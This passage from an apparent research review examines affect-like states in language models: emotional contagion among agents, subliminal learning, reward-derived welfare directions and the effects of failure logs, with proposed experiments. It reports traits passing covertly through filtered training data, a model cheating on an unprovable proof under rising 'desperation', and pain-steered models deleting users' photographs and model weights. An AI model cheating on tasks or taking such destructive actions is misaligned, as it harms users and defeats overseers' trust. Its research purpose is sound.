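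Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, found a similar drift towards neutrality. They gave four models thousands of people's Twitter and Reddit posts about climate change, and had the models either reply to each post or continue it as its author. When Google's Gemma 2 replied to Reddit comments, more than half of its replies were neutral, whichever emotion the comment expressed. When it continued the comments, it kept the emotion of 34% of angry ones and 38% of fearful ones. Replies were generally less emotional than continuations in all four models. However, Gemma sometimes turned other emotions into anger.

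The role the model plays may explain much of the difference from Fazzi and colleagues' results. Their models played characters with assigned moods, whereas a model replying to a post answers as itself, as most working agents do. Emotional tone may therefore fade quickly when agents pass messages along. If each agent kept half the emotional intensity of the message it received, only an eighth would remain after three agents. But a message could change a model's internal state even if the model's reply is neutral, and Xu, Fan and colleagues measured only the text.

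### From sad news to a group

In *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to create a negative state in models before letting them interact. They showed models from eight families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen, one sad news story in each of 15 rounds, and gave them psychological questionnaires during the process. Depression scores generally rose until about round eight, levelled off, and then fell in several models. Aggression and fear scores stayed fairly flat. Xu, Wu and colleagues interpret the late fall in depression scores as "defensive numbing", but a model might also answer differently because it has already seen the same questionnaire several times.

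The researchers then formed groups of eight agents to discuss controversial topics. Some groups contained one agent that had been exposed to the sad news and seven that had not, and others had the opposite ratio. Evaluators read the dialogues and judged whether the exposed agents had influenced the others. A single exposed agent had little effect. When seven exposed agents from different model families were grouped with one unexposed agent, evaluators found emotional influence in every dialogue.

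Xu, Wu and colleagues also labelled the models by role. "Initiators", such as Qwen and DeepSeek, often set the emotional tone. "Absorbers", such as the OpenAI models, readily adopted it when they were in the minority. "Firewalls", such as Gemini and GLM, kept their own style. These labels rest on little evidence, because each type of group had only 14 to 17 dialogues. If the eight families took turns as the lone unexposed agent, each was in that position about twice. Kimi appears as both an initiator and an absorber, and Grok as both an initiator and a firewall, depending on its instructions.

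The group results don't show whether emotion or opinion spreads between agents. An agent that reads seven others' arguments for a bleak view of marriage or work may come to share the view, or may just agree with the majority, much as sycophantic models agree with users. Biased statements were also more common in the groups with the strongest emotional influence, as we would expect if agents were adopting one another's views. The experiment needs a comparison in which seven agents argue for the same positions in a calm tone.

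The experiment measures tone as judged by readers. Self-reports tracked the exposed agents' state during the sad news, but no probe measured the agents that joined them later. In a test of unrelated tasks after the news, translation, summarising and factual answers barely changed. However, the models in that test had read the news themselves, so the result doesn't show whether an agent's behaviour changes after it talks to a saddened one.

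### Posts and replies on Moltbook

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied agents outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents. They collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,000 agents from the site's first month, January to February 2026. A language model labelled the emotion of posts and comments and whether they attacked another agent. The agents expressed more joy and trust and less anger than people on Reddit, and far fewer of their comments were hostile. Most hostile comments received no reply, and most replies to the others were neutral.

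Hostility tended to cluster. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, the hostile share of later comments rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a provocative topic could produce the same pattern by attracting hostile comments from agents that would have written them without seeing any other hostility.

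Spam on the site is an example of such a shared cause. Agents flooded the site with automated posts for trading a token, which made up 57% of all posts in the data. Agents in many communities complained, some of them angrily, so two angry complaints in the same thread may both be reactions to the spam. The spam could also make hostility look more contagious than it is. If Feng and colleagues kept these posts in the comparison, the posts may have lowered the rate of hostility under non-hostile posts, since agents have little to argue about in a string of trading code.

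Agents may also seek out others who already express similar emotions. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a society of 50 agents ten times and let the agents choose whom to contact. Pairs whose messages expressed similar and unusually strong emotions at first contact were 1.24 times as likely as the average pair to form a lasting connection. An observer who saw only the lasting pairs might conclude that one partner had influenced the other, even though their emotions matched from the start. The higher likelihood did not appear in ten further runs with Llama 4 Scout.

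In that study, the agents ran on Qwen, but the activation probes were applied to a separate Llama model that read the agents' messages. The probes were therefore a more sophisticated way of scoring the emotional tone of the text, and did not measure the state of the agent that wrote or received it.

Alisch and colleagues also tested behaviour outside the conversation. They swapped memory notes between an agent with a strongly authoritarian personality and other agents. Averaged over 20 pairs, the swap moved agents' scores on a battery of personality tests about 60% of the way towards those of the agent whose notes they received. Text written by one agent can therefore change how another behaves on tests unrelated to their conversations. However, the tests measured personality rather than emotion, and all 20 pairs involved the same authoritarian agent. The same design would be a useful test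 of emotion if some agents received notes from a distressed agent and others received notes recording the same events calmly.

### Learning from another model's outputs

An agent can also influence another when developers train the second agent on text the first produced. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that has no apparent connection with the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. After training on the remaining sequences, a copy of the same model chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

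*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's activations. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student starts with the same weights, and training it to reproduce those numbers shifts its activations in nearly the same direction. This shift also affects its answers about animals.

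The study tested this explanation with two interventions. Removing the direction from a teacher that had the instruction eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Training on output from a model that lacked the instruction but was steered along the direction transferred the preference. Emotion directions lie in the same activation space, so affect could plausibly transfer in a similar way.

#### Faithful paraphrases

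Gisler and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary sentences, which are more typical training data than number sequences. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and, for comparison, another copy on paraphrases by a model that had not been given the instruction.

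The dolphin-loving teacher raised its student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points over the comparison student. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

The effect was about as strong when the sentences disparaged the animal. A dolphin-loving teacher that faithfully paraphrased claims such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" still raised its student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. When the ordinary teacher paraphrased the same insults, the student's preference didn't change significantly, so frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain the result. A developer reading the training text would have seen only hostility to dolphins.

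#### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a low-cost method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is an original weight matrix, B and A are the small matrices that training adjusts, and α controls the size of the addition. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how complex the addition can be. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

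Nief and colleagues found that transfer in open models was usually strongest with adapters of intermediate rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. One possible explanation is that a student trained with a low-rank adapter reproduces the teacher's numbers by adopting its general bias, while full fine-tuning can learn the number patterns separately from that bias.

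Transfer also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. With a rank-32 LoRA adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. In tests with two other animals, cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the researchers turned on the adapter only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt. A student trained under one prompt might therefore show little of the trait when deployed under another.

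These results show that the effect is fragile in open models, but calling it an "artefact" in general may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues obtained their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues also used. OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation covers those results. Developers also use LoRA widely, so an effect that occurs only with LoRA could still matter in practice.

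#### Preference or affective state

All of these experiments transfer a preference for something. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) comes closer to testing valence. It trained students on numbers generated by teachers instructed to love, hate or simply think about owls or the colour crimson, then examined how the students represented unrelated images. The representations shifted towards the owl or the colour by a similar amount in all three cases, so the shift reflected the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it.

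The teachers' attitude did affect the students' written answers. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it. For owls the figures were 9% and 0%. But students whose teachers hated owls or crimson still gave the hated thing a higher probability than the original model did, so part of what they acquired was again the topic rather than the attitude. Even a clear transfer of liking or disliking would show only that an attitude to one thing had passed on. To count as a mood, the state would also have to affect answers unrelated to owls or crimson.

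No published study appears to show an affective state passing between models in this way. The best reason to think one might is that Cloud and colleagues transferred a broad disposition. Teacher models trained to behave badly in general passed this tendency on through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Milano and Marocco trained a version of Qwen to choose depressive responses, and it would be a convenient teacher for a direct test. Researchers could have this version and the original Qwen each paraphrase neutral sentences, then train a fresh copy of the original on each set of paraphrases. They would then compare the two students' valence readings on neutral text and their completions of prompts such as "I feel". They should also vary the system prompt and the LoRA rank, since finding no transfer under one combination would not rule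 it out under others.

### A sound test of contagion

A convincing experiment on agents that exchange messages needs to hold the facts constant. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) is a useful model. It used five versions of a post about leaving a job after five years, taking a new one and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion (anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope). It passed each version along 100 chains of 100 agents. The facts still differ slightly, because the angry version describes the departure as forced, and a reader could respond to that detail rather than to the anger.

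In a test with working agents, one agent could send another either a distressed or a neutral version of a status report on a program. In both versions, the sender would report that three tests failed because a file was missing and that someone has since restored it. Both need to mention the fix because alarm is itself evidence of danger, as in Durupinar's crowd. To check whether the two versions convey the same information, the experimenters could ask a separate group of readers how likely the program is to fail again. If the distressed version led to higher estimates, the information would differ.

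After the report, every reader would process the same neutral passage, such as a description of a bridge, while a probe measured the reader's valence at several layers. The experimenters would also take a measurement on a similar passage before the report. Even on neutral text, these measurements would not show whose distress the probe detects. Another version could present the distressed report as a quotation from a novel. If the measurement shifted just as much, the model might be responding to any distress it had read about, rather than to its colleague's in particular.

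The reader would then do something unrelated, such as grading a short essay on a fixed scale. The experimenters would use the grade to measure any change in behaviour, and the reader's reply to the sender to measure tone. They would take each measurement on a separate copy of the conversation, so that writing a sympathetic reply could not influence the grade. If the reply became gloomier but the probe reading and the grade stayed the same, the reader would only have matched the sender's tone.

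Scripted reports allow precise control, but they can't show whether agents affect each other when they write freely. Testing that requires pairs of agents to work on real tasks, where partners share the same successes and failures. A shuffled-sender control separates the effects of this shared experience from contagion. Suppose 100 pairs work on versions of the same task, some easier than others. In half of the pairs, chosen at random, the software rewrites each message from the partner to match the tone of a message from a sender in another pair, while keeping the facts about the reader's own task.

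If a reader's state after shuffling still tracks that of its original partner, whose tone it never encountered, the two are reacting to the same events. If it tracks the state of the sender whose tone it received, the messages are affecting it. Suppose the correlation between partners' valence readings is 0.5 in ordinary pairs and 0.4 between original partners after shuffling. Shared circumstances would then account for most of the match. Random assignment also prevents agents from choosing partners who already resemble them.

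To show that a state can spread beyond one reader, the experimenters would pass the reader's next message to a third agent that had not seen the original report. A neutral reply would often stop the spread here, even if the first reader's internal state had changed. The test should also use several models as senders and readers in different combinations, because a state may fail to spread when the sender hardly shows it. Durupinar's wave of panic failed for this reason, so the result doesn't show how readily the other agents would have caught the alarm.

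## Testing whether a state arises from the agent's own actions and outcomes

Success and failure can affect a model both during training and after deployment. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so its effect lasts into every later conversation. After deployment, the weights usually stay fixed, and a failed test only adds text to the context. Evidence that rewards in training shape affect-like states therefore doesn't show that a deployed agent's failures produce them.

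### Reward in a maze of emoji

Most behaviour that developers reward already has associations from the training text. Rewarding a model for writing insecure code, for example, ties the reward to something that text describes as bad. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, another version of *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tried to remove such associations. They trained several language models to move up, down, left or right through a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional tone, such as a ruler, a card index and a receipt. One kind of tile gave a reward, another gave a penalty, and the third marked the ordinary path. A public replication by the Hugging Face user davidafrica, *functional-wellbeing*, lists the values as +20, −10 and −0.1 per step.

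After training, Han and colleagues computed a reward vector by averaging the activations for moves that led to the rewarded tile and subtracting the average for the other moves. They computed a punishment vector the same way for the penalty tile. They then tested both vectors on material unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made words for failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligned with negative emotion concepts. Steering with it produced negative self-reports, doubt, excessive backtracking and refusals of harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

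The most important control swapped the rewarded and punished emoji. The effects remained, so they came from the reward and not from the emoji themselves. They also held across model families, model sizes and reinforcement-learning algorithms, and largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. The effects may therefore depend on the model learning to treat some outcomes as goals and others as things to avoid, whatever the training method.

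Han and colleagues argue that maze training uses a direction the model already has. Before training, they computed vectors from the same kinds of moves and found that emotion concepts showed little order along them, whereas after training the pleasant and unpleasant emotions separated clearly. The maze therefore carried almost no valence until the models learned which tiles were good. They then added the trained models' vectors to the original models, which had never seen the maze, and sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal changed in the same way. If training had created the direction, there would be no reason for the original models' later layers to respond to it in such an organised way. The effects also appeared in base models, which suggests that the direction comes from pretraining.

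It is less clear whether training in the maze has lasting effects. There is no good evidence that a trained model favors the rewarded emoji outside the maze. The experiment also doesn't test whether receiving many penalties gives a model a lasting low mood. Researchers could test this by comparing valence readings on neutral text from two models that davidafrica has released, one trained in a generous maze and the other in a maze with few rewards.

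### Whether the calculation forces the vectors apart

The reward and punishment vectors point in nearly opposite directions, as one would expect of the two ends of a single scale. But the calculation itself could produce much of this. Let g, m and p be the average activations for moves that lead to the rewarded tile, the penalty tile and the ordinary path. If the maze had no ordinary path, the reward vector would be g − m and the punishment vector m − g, which are exact opposites whatever the model computes. With the path included, the vectors are

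v_reward = g − (m + p)/2

v_punishment = m − (g + p)/2

Each vector still subtracts part of the average that the other starts from. Suppose the three kinds of move had nothing in common, so that g = (1, 0, 0), m = (0, 1, 0) and p = (0, 0, 1). The vectors would be (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and their cosine similarity would be −0.5 instead of 0.

Han and colleagues address this objection by comparing each kind of move with the path alone, using g − p and m − p. In the example, these vectors are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), with a cosine similarity of +0.5, so subtracting p from both makes them more similar. In the trained models, the two vectors still pointed in opposite directions, which largely answers the objection. However, the three averages form more of a triangle than a straight line, so ordinary moves do not fall directly between good and bad ones.

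In a replication, davidafrica obtained a similarity of −0.86 in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and gives the original study's figure as about −0.85. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached −0.54. If the replication used the pooled calculation, −0.54 is hardly stronger than the similarity three unrelated averages would produce.

The change during training is more convincing. In the larger Qwen model, the similarity fell from +0.15 after 100 training steps to −0.86 by step 375. A Llama model that failed to master the maze ended at +0.09. The vectors therefore seem to separate as a model learns which outcomes are good, although the replication covers only three models so far.

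### Registering failure and overreacting to it

Deployed agents receive no reward, so results from ordinary questions are more relevant to them. Han and colleagues measured activations along the axis while models answered mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Activations lay further towards the rewarded end for correct answers than for wrong ones. This difference held among answers given with similar confidence, and it also appeared in models that had never trained on the maze.

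The axis therefore tracks something about the model's own performance. Difficulty could explain part of the result, because hard questions lead to more wrong answers and may also shift the reading directly. A stricter test would have a model answer each question many times and compare the readings for its right and wrong answers within each question.

A drop in the welfare axis reading after a wrong answer does not necessarily indicate anything like distress. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, an essay on how to improve functional welfare, distinguishes registering failure from overreacting to it. An agent that notices a failed test and tries another method has registered the failure. If it then refuses an unrelated harmless request, it has overreacted. The welfare axis combines the two, since its reading depends on whether answers are correct and steering along it causes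 refusals.

A developer who wants to remove a negative state could train a failing model to have the same activations as a successful one. The model might then stop refusing requests and sound more cheerful, but only because it no longer detects that it is failing. The essay also argues that, apart from some behaviour in Gemma 3, there is too little evidence that current models naturally enter low-welfare states that affect many kinds of behaviour.

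### Claude during difficult tasks

Anthropic looks for signs of distress in its models before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses "answer thrashing", in which the model keeps switching between answers as it reasons. Anthropic also examined how active emotion-related features were during answer thrashing and other reasoning difficulties.

Answer thrashing could be an unusually clear case of a state that arises from a model's own activity, because no user rejects an answer and no other agent sends a message. However, the model reads its own words as it writes, and a passage that keeps contradicting itself may activate features for confusion or frustration in any model that reads it. Researchers could test this by giving a fresh copy of the model the same passage, labelled as another system's reasoning. Comparing the activations in the two cases would show how much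 they depend on whether the difficulty is the model's own.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on distress after task failure and the behaviour it may drive, though Anthropic calls the model the most psychologically settled it had yet trained. Peiris reports that during the model's attempt at the unprovable proof, the desperation reading also spiked briefly after its first fall, when the model doubted that its trivial trick would work.

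Peiris describes no outside verdict on the proof at these moments, so the reading appears to follow the model's own estimate of its progress. A representation of functional welfare should behave this way, since it concerns how well things seem to be going. The estimate can be wrong, as it was here, so an operator cannot infer from a calm reading that the task has succeeded.

Anthropic treats the rise in desperation before a cheat as evidence that negative affect may drive bad behaviour. Peiris's situational account is that running out of options may produce both the desperation and the cheating. The steering results do not show which explanation is right for these particular cheats. Peiris proposes checking when features associated with reward hacking activate. If they activate before or as desperation rises, desperation is more likely to accompany the cheating than to cause it. Anthropic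 has not reported those features for the task-failure episodes.

Timing would not fully answer the question, because both signals could result from the same hopeless situation. A stronger test would hold the situation constant and suppress the desperation direction while the model works on an impossible task. If the model cheated just as often with suppression as without it, the natural rise in desperation would probably not be necessary for cheating. The test should also measure how hard the model tries before it cheats, since suppression might make it give up earlier.

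### Harm to the model and harm to the user

Emotion directions often respond to emotion in a text regardless of who feels it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that responds mainly to harm aimed at the model. They built a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain. Cognitive pain covers prolonged confusion and repeated failure, which makes the direction relevant to agents. The comparison sentences described fear, other negative emotions, things going badly in the world, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts.

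As in the maze study, the choice of contrast affects the result. The pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. When Tagliabue and colleagues rebuilt all the directions against the same neutral sentences, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Pain therefore shares much of its representation with other negative states. The part left after removing this overlap is still consistent across models, and the later tests use that part.

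Tagliabue and colleagues then gave the models 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work. In others, the user described their own suffering or discussed something neutral. The researchers standardised the readings within each model, so zero was the average across all conversations and one unit was one standard deviation.

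Pain readings averaged +0.43 when the user mistreated the model, −0.35 in neutral conversations and −0.60 when the user was suffering. In every model, pain readings were higher for mistreatment than for user suffering. Readings for fear and negative emotion were instead higher when the user was suffering than when the user mistreated the model. Repeated rejection, the category closest to failing a task, had the second-highest pain reading at +0.72, behind gaslighting at +0.85. Threats to shut the model down had a higher reading for fear (+0.70) than for pain (+0.23).

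User suffering may score low partly because the words associated with the low end of the direction include "concern" as well as "calm". A model about to write a concerned reply to a grieving user could therefore score low. But user suffering scores only 0.25 below the neutral conversations, while mistreatment scores 0.78 above them, so this cannot explain most of the gap between the two.

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether the wording alone could explain the result. They rewrote 60 conversations so that users directed the same words at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This cut the rise in the pain reading above the neutral conversations by about half, so the response depends partly, but not entirely, on whom the insult targets.

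Another control used messages that praised the model, validated it or showed it compassion. These messages averaged −0.03, which is 0.32 above the neutral conversations. Being the subject of an emotional message, even a kind one, might therefore account for about two-fifths of the rise seen with mistreatment. Averaged word vectors did not reproduce the difference between harm to the model and the user's suffering, so the vocabulary of the conversations does not fully explain that difference.

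It is still uncertain whether the direction represents the model's own pain. The researchers took each reading just before the model replied, so the direction may represent the pain of whoever speaks next. The difference also appeared in base models, which have no trained assistant character. Ferrara's tests with quoted insults support this interpretation, since insults aimed at the assistant did not consistently produce higher readings than those aimed at others. The direction may respond more to the speaker's role in a live conversation than to any lasting sense of self.

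For agents, the more serious limitation is that each rejection in these conversations comes from a person. As with Gemma's response to rejection, a model could be reacting to disapproval rather than to the failure of its work. An experimenter could separate the two by replacing the user's rejection with a plain compiler error. If the pain reading still rose, disapproval could not be the reason.

### Paying for relief

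Animals in pain may prefer food that contains an effective painkiller, and researchers can measure how much an animal will give up for relief. Tagliabue and colleagues adapted this idea for Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They steered each model along the pain direction and offered a button that would end the steering. They made the alternatives increasingly valuable, so that the model had to give up more to press the button. They also included a fake button, because a model seeking relief should stop pressing once the steering ends but continue if nothing changes.

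The steered models made destructive choices, but these choices don't clearly show that the models were seeking relief. They pressed buttons that would delete the user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. They did so even when they got nothing in return. When the steered 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time.

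General confusion does not seem to explain this, because steering barely changed that model's accuracy on factual questions (69%, compared with 68.5% without steering). Fear directions and random directions of the same length led to far fewer harmful choices. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain direction mostly disrupts the models' avoidance of harm rather than making them try to escape the state. The models had also been fine-tuned not to deny that they could feel pain, so versions without this fine-tuning might behave differently.

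Other evidence for relief-seeking is weaker on this point. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can. Berg and Kaiser's model often cleared negative steering, but it didn't have to give up anything to do so.

None of the steering experiments shows that an agent will give up resources to escape a state caused by its own failures. To test that, an experimenter could give an agent a long run of failures, then let it spend part of its remaining budget to switch to another task of equal difficulty. A second group of agents would have the same failures but be offered a switch to more of the same task. If both groups accepted equally often, the agents would probably not be spending their budget to escape that task. The two tasks would also need the same chance of success, because leaving a task that seems impossible can be good planning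 without any negative state.

### Errors in the log

An agent can perform worse after failing without being in any affect-like state. Its log is longer, so useful information is harder to find. The log also contains mistakes, and a language model may continue the pattern. The main tests in *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model, Qwen3-8B, completed 40.1% of its tasks when its log contained no errors, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the log.

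This comparison cannot show that errors cause later failure, because hard tasks produce more errors and are also harder to complete. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped attempts a quarter or half of the way through and continued each from the same situation with different histories. They inserted up to three invalid actions and the resulting error messages in one version, and the same number of neutral turns of matching length in another. The state of the simulated room and the number of remaining actions stayed the same.

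| Turns inserted | Loss from failed turns (quarter, half) | Loss from neutral turns (quarter, half) | Extra loss from failure content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7, 4.3 points | 0.9, 2.3 points | 3.8, 2.0 points |
| 2 | 5.7, 6.0 points | 3.8, 3.0 points | 1.9, 3.0 points |
| 3 | 8.2, 8.8 points | 5.6, 5.9 points | 2.6, 2.9 points |

With three insertions, about two-thirds of the loss also occurred with neutral text. The failure content itself accounted for only 2.6 or 2.9 percentage points. This additional loss did not clearly grow as the number of failures rose from one to three. It should have grown if each failure deepened a distress-like state that impaired the agent. However, the numbers are small enough that a gradual increase could have gone undetected, and three failures may be too few to produce one.

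Even the remaining 2 to 4 points are not evidence of an affect-like state, because Wang and colleagues measured behaviour but not activations and did not identify the mechanism. One of their examples fits the idea that error text alone makes further errors more likely. The agent picked up a bowl, tried an unavailable action, and then got stuck in a series of invalid actions.

An experimenter could test whether an agent does worse after failures because it copies its own mistakes. The agent would take a correct action, and the log would then show a server timeout. If its next actions were still worse than after a neutral message of equal length, copying an invalid action could not explain the difference. The agent might still draw a practical conclusion, such as that the server is unreliable, so the log would also need to show that the server had recovered. A test on a different task would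 then show whether the effect extended beyond caution about the server.

Deleting one failed turn from the log also raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The much larger second gain does not show that each additional error does more harm, because deletion shortens the log and the two results come from different sets of attempts.

Wang and colleagues used these findings to train agents to make fewer invalid actions. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B completed 41.2% of tasks after this training, compared with 31.2% after training that rewarded only final success. Among attempts that still contained an error, the success rates were 52.4% and 21.0%, respectively. The agent may have recovered better from errors, or it may have made less serious ones. The comparison does not show why performance usually drops after failure.

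### Failures due to chance

A tool's failure is normally evidence that it may be a poor tool, which gives an agent good reason to avoid it. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) removed most of this evidence by assigning outcomes by design. The study created 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools and a long record of their past performance. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of runs and the worse one in 50–70%. After a scripted agent chose a tool, the experiment assigned it a success or a temporary failure. One more failure would never make the better tool look like the worse choice.

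A language model read the scripted run and wrote a lesson for future use. A new session of the same model then received the lesson, the full performance record and the result of the previous run, and chose a tool. Because the session was new, the failure could influence the choice only through that text.

The models' shift toward the worse tool depended on both the written lesson and the report of a failure. When the better tool had failed and the memory contained an irrelevant note, 11 models chose the worse tool in an average of 0.4% of runs. The figure rose to 11.6% with a lesson written from the failure, but was again 0.4% with a lesson written from a success. With the failure lesson and a report in the new session that the better tool had just succeeded, the models chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs.

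Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because a recent failure could be a sign of a continuing fault unless the record rules that out. In half of the tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent. Nakayashiki found that the failure lesson made the choice depend more on the last outcome than an irrelevant note did. The difference was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 points in tasks where the record didn't mention independence. Only the smaller effect is clearly an error, because the model had no reason to suspect a continuing fault when the record described failures as independent.

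Lucky successes had no comparable effect. When the worse tool happened to succeed, lessons added only 0.2 points to the corresponding measure. This asymmetry may partly reflect the lesson-writing instructions, which differed between successes and failures. After a failure, the model had to write concrete recovery procedures, which encouraged it to recommend a change even when none was needed. The asymmetry is therefore hard to compare with the stronger response to negative states in Berg and Kaiser's experiment.

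Nakayashiki tested an alternative instruction that was worded the same after success and failure and allowed the model to say that no change was necessary. Choices of the worse tool after an unlucky failure fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. Adding a short reminder instead, to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, reduced them to 7.5%. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from asking for a remedy. The alternative instruction changed two things at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

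With the original instructions, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of runs after reading a lesson from an unlucky failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance". Three of the lessons that changed a choice advised switching tools after an error within a run, and the new session applied this advice to the start of the next run. This looks like a rule applied too broadly, which requires no distress. The study did not measure the models' activations or the emotional tone of the lessons, so it neither supports nor rules out an additional effect of affect.

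### Making failure random

Randomly assigned outcomes would make a better test of affect-like states, because they would separate failure from task difficulty. Suppose an agent has to request 20 files and always makes the correct request, but a coin toss decides whether each request succeeds. Each result appears in the log only as "K7" or "Q2", and the instructions explain what the codes mean. For half of the agents, K7 means success and Q2 means failure, and the reverse is true for the other half.

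This test uses the same logic as the emoji swap in the maze. Two agents can process the same sequence of codes, but the codes mean mostly success for one and mostly failure for the other. After the last request, both would read the same neutral passage while a probe measures valence. Emotional words in the log could not explain a difference in valence, so it would have to come from what the results meant for the task.

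The experimenter would then repeat the test, but with instructions saying that another agent had made the requests and that the model had no stake in them. If the reading changed by the same amount, the model would be representing that someone had failed, much as it stored the valence of a place regardless of whether Maya or the model had visited it. A larger change for the model's own requests could mean that ownership matters, or only that the model had a stake in the result. To separate these explanations, the experimenter should also include a case in which another agent makes the requests and its success helps the model.

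## Testing effects on judgement and choice

An agent's valence reading could fall after a run of unlucky failures without affecting its later decisions. To test for an effect, experimenters induce a state, confirm that it took hold, and then measure a judgement about something unrelated, so that the events used to induce the state give the agent no reason to change that judgement. For example, an agent that has seen 15 of its 20 file requests fail may have reason to distrust the file server, but not to recommend a longer sentence for a burglar.

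Few published experiments do all of this. Some check the emotion in the prompt rather than the model's state, and in others the emotion also gives information about the case. Their results range from no average effect to a complete refusal to gamble.

### What each kind of induction also changes

Prompting is the easiest way to try to induce an affect-like state. An experimenter can tell a model that it is afraid, ask it to imagine a frightening scene, or write a message from a frightened user. But an instruction to feel afraid also reveals what the experimenter expects, and a scene includes facts that could themselves affect the model's choices. One anger scene in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an employer who replaces a hard-working friend with someone who had contributed nothing. If a model then gambles differently,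 the cause could be anger or the reminder that effort can go unrewarded.

A history of failures or hostile messages is closer to what agents encounter in practice, but it has the same drawbacks as a log full of errors. It lengthens the context, gives the agent mistakes to copy and contains evidence about the tools.

Steering leaves the prompt unchanged but can damage the model's language. Choi and Weber's model stayed fluent when steered towards joy but produced incoherent text full of garbled profanity when steered towards anger. A bad decision made under that anger steering would be weak evidence of how anger affects choice.

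Experimenters also cannot rely on the model's own report to confirm that an induction worked. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this for risk-taking, which is a disposition rather than an emotion. They steered four open models with directions from several sources, then gave them two questionnaires and two games of chance. In one game, the player turns over cards for points and decides when to stop.

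Directions derived from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 tests, but they changed the choices in none of 40. Directions derived from the model's own choices changed its behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. Only 7% of the change in behaviour remained when the researchers switched to the other game.

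Steering directions built from instructions to take risks seemed to affect both judgement and choice. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed unintended cues from these directions, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. A model steered towards risk in a card game may therefore choose some options partly because their numbers are larger.

A probe reading on neutral text, as in the proposed test of contagion, is a better check. Experimenters should take one reading before the judgement and one after, because a state that fades in between is unlikely to have much effect. They should also measure more than one kind of decision.

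### A gambling game with no stable average effect

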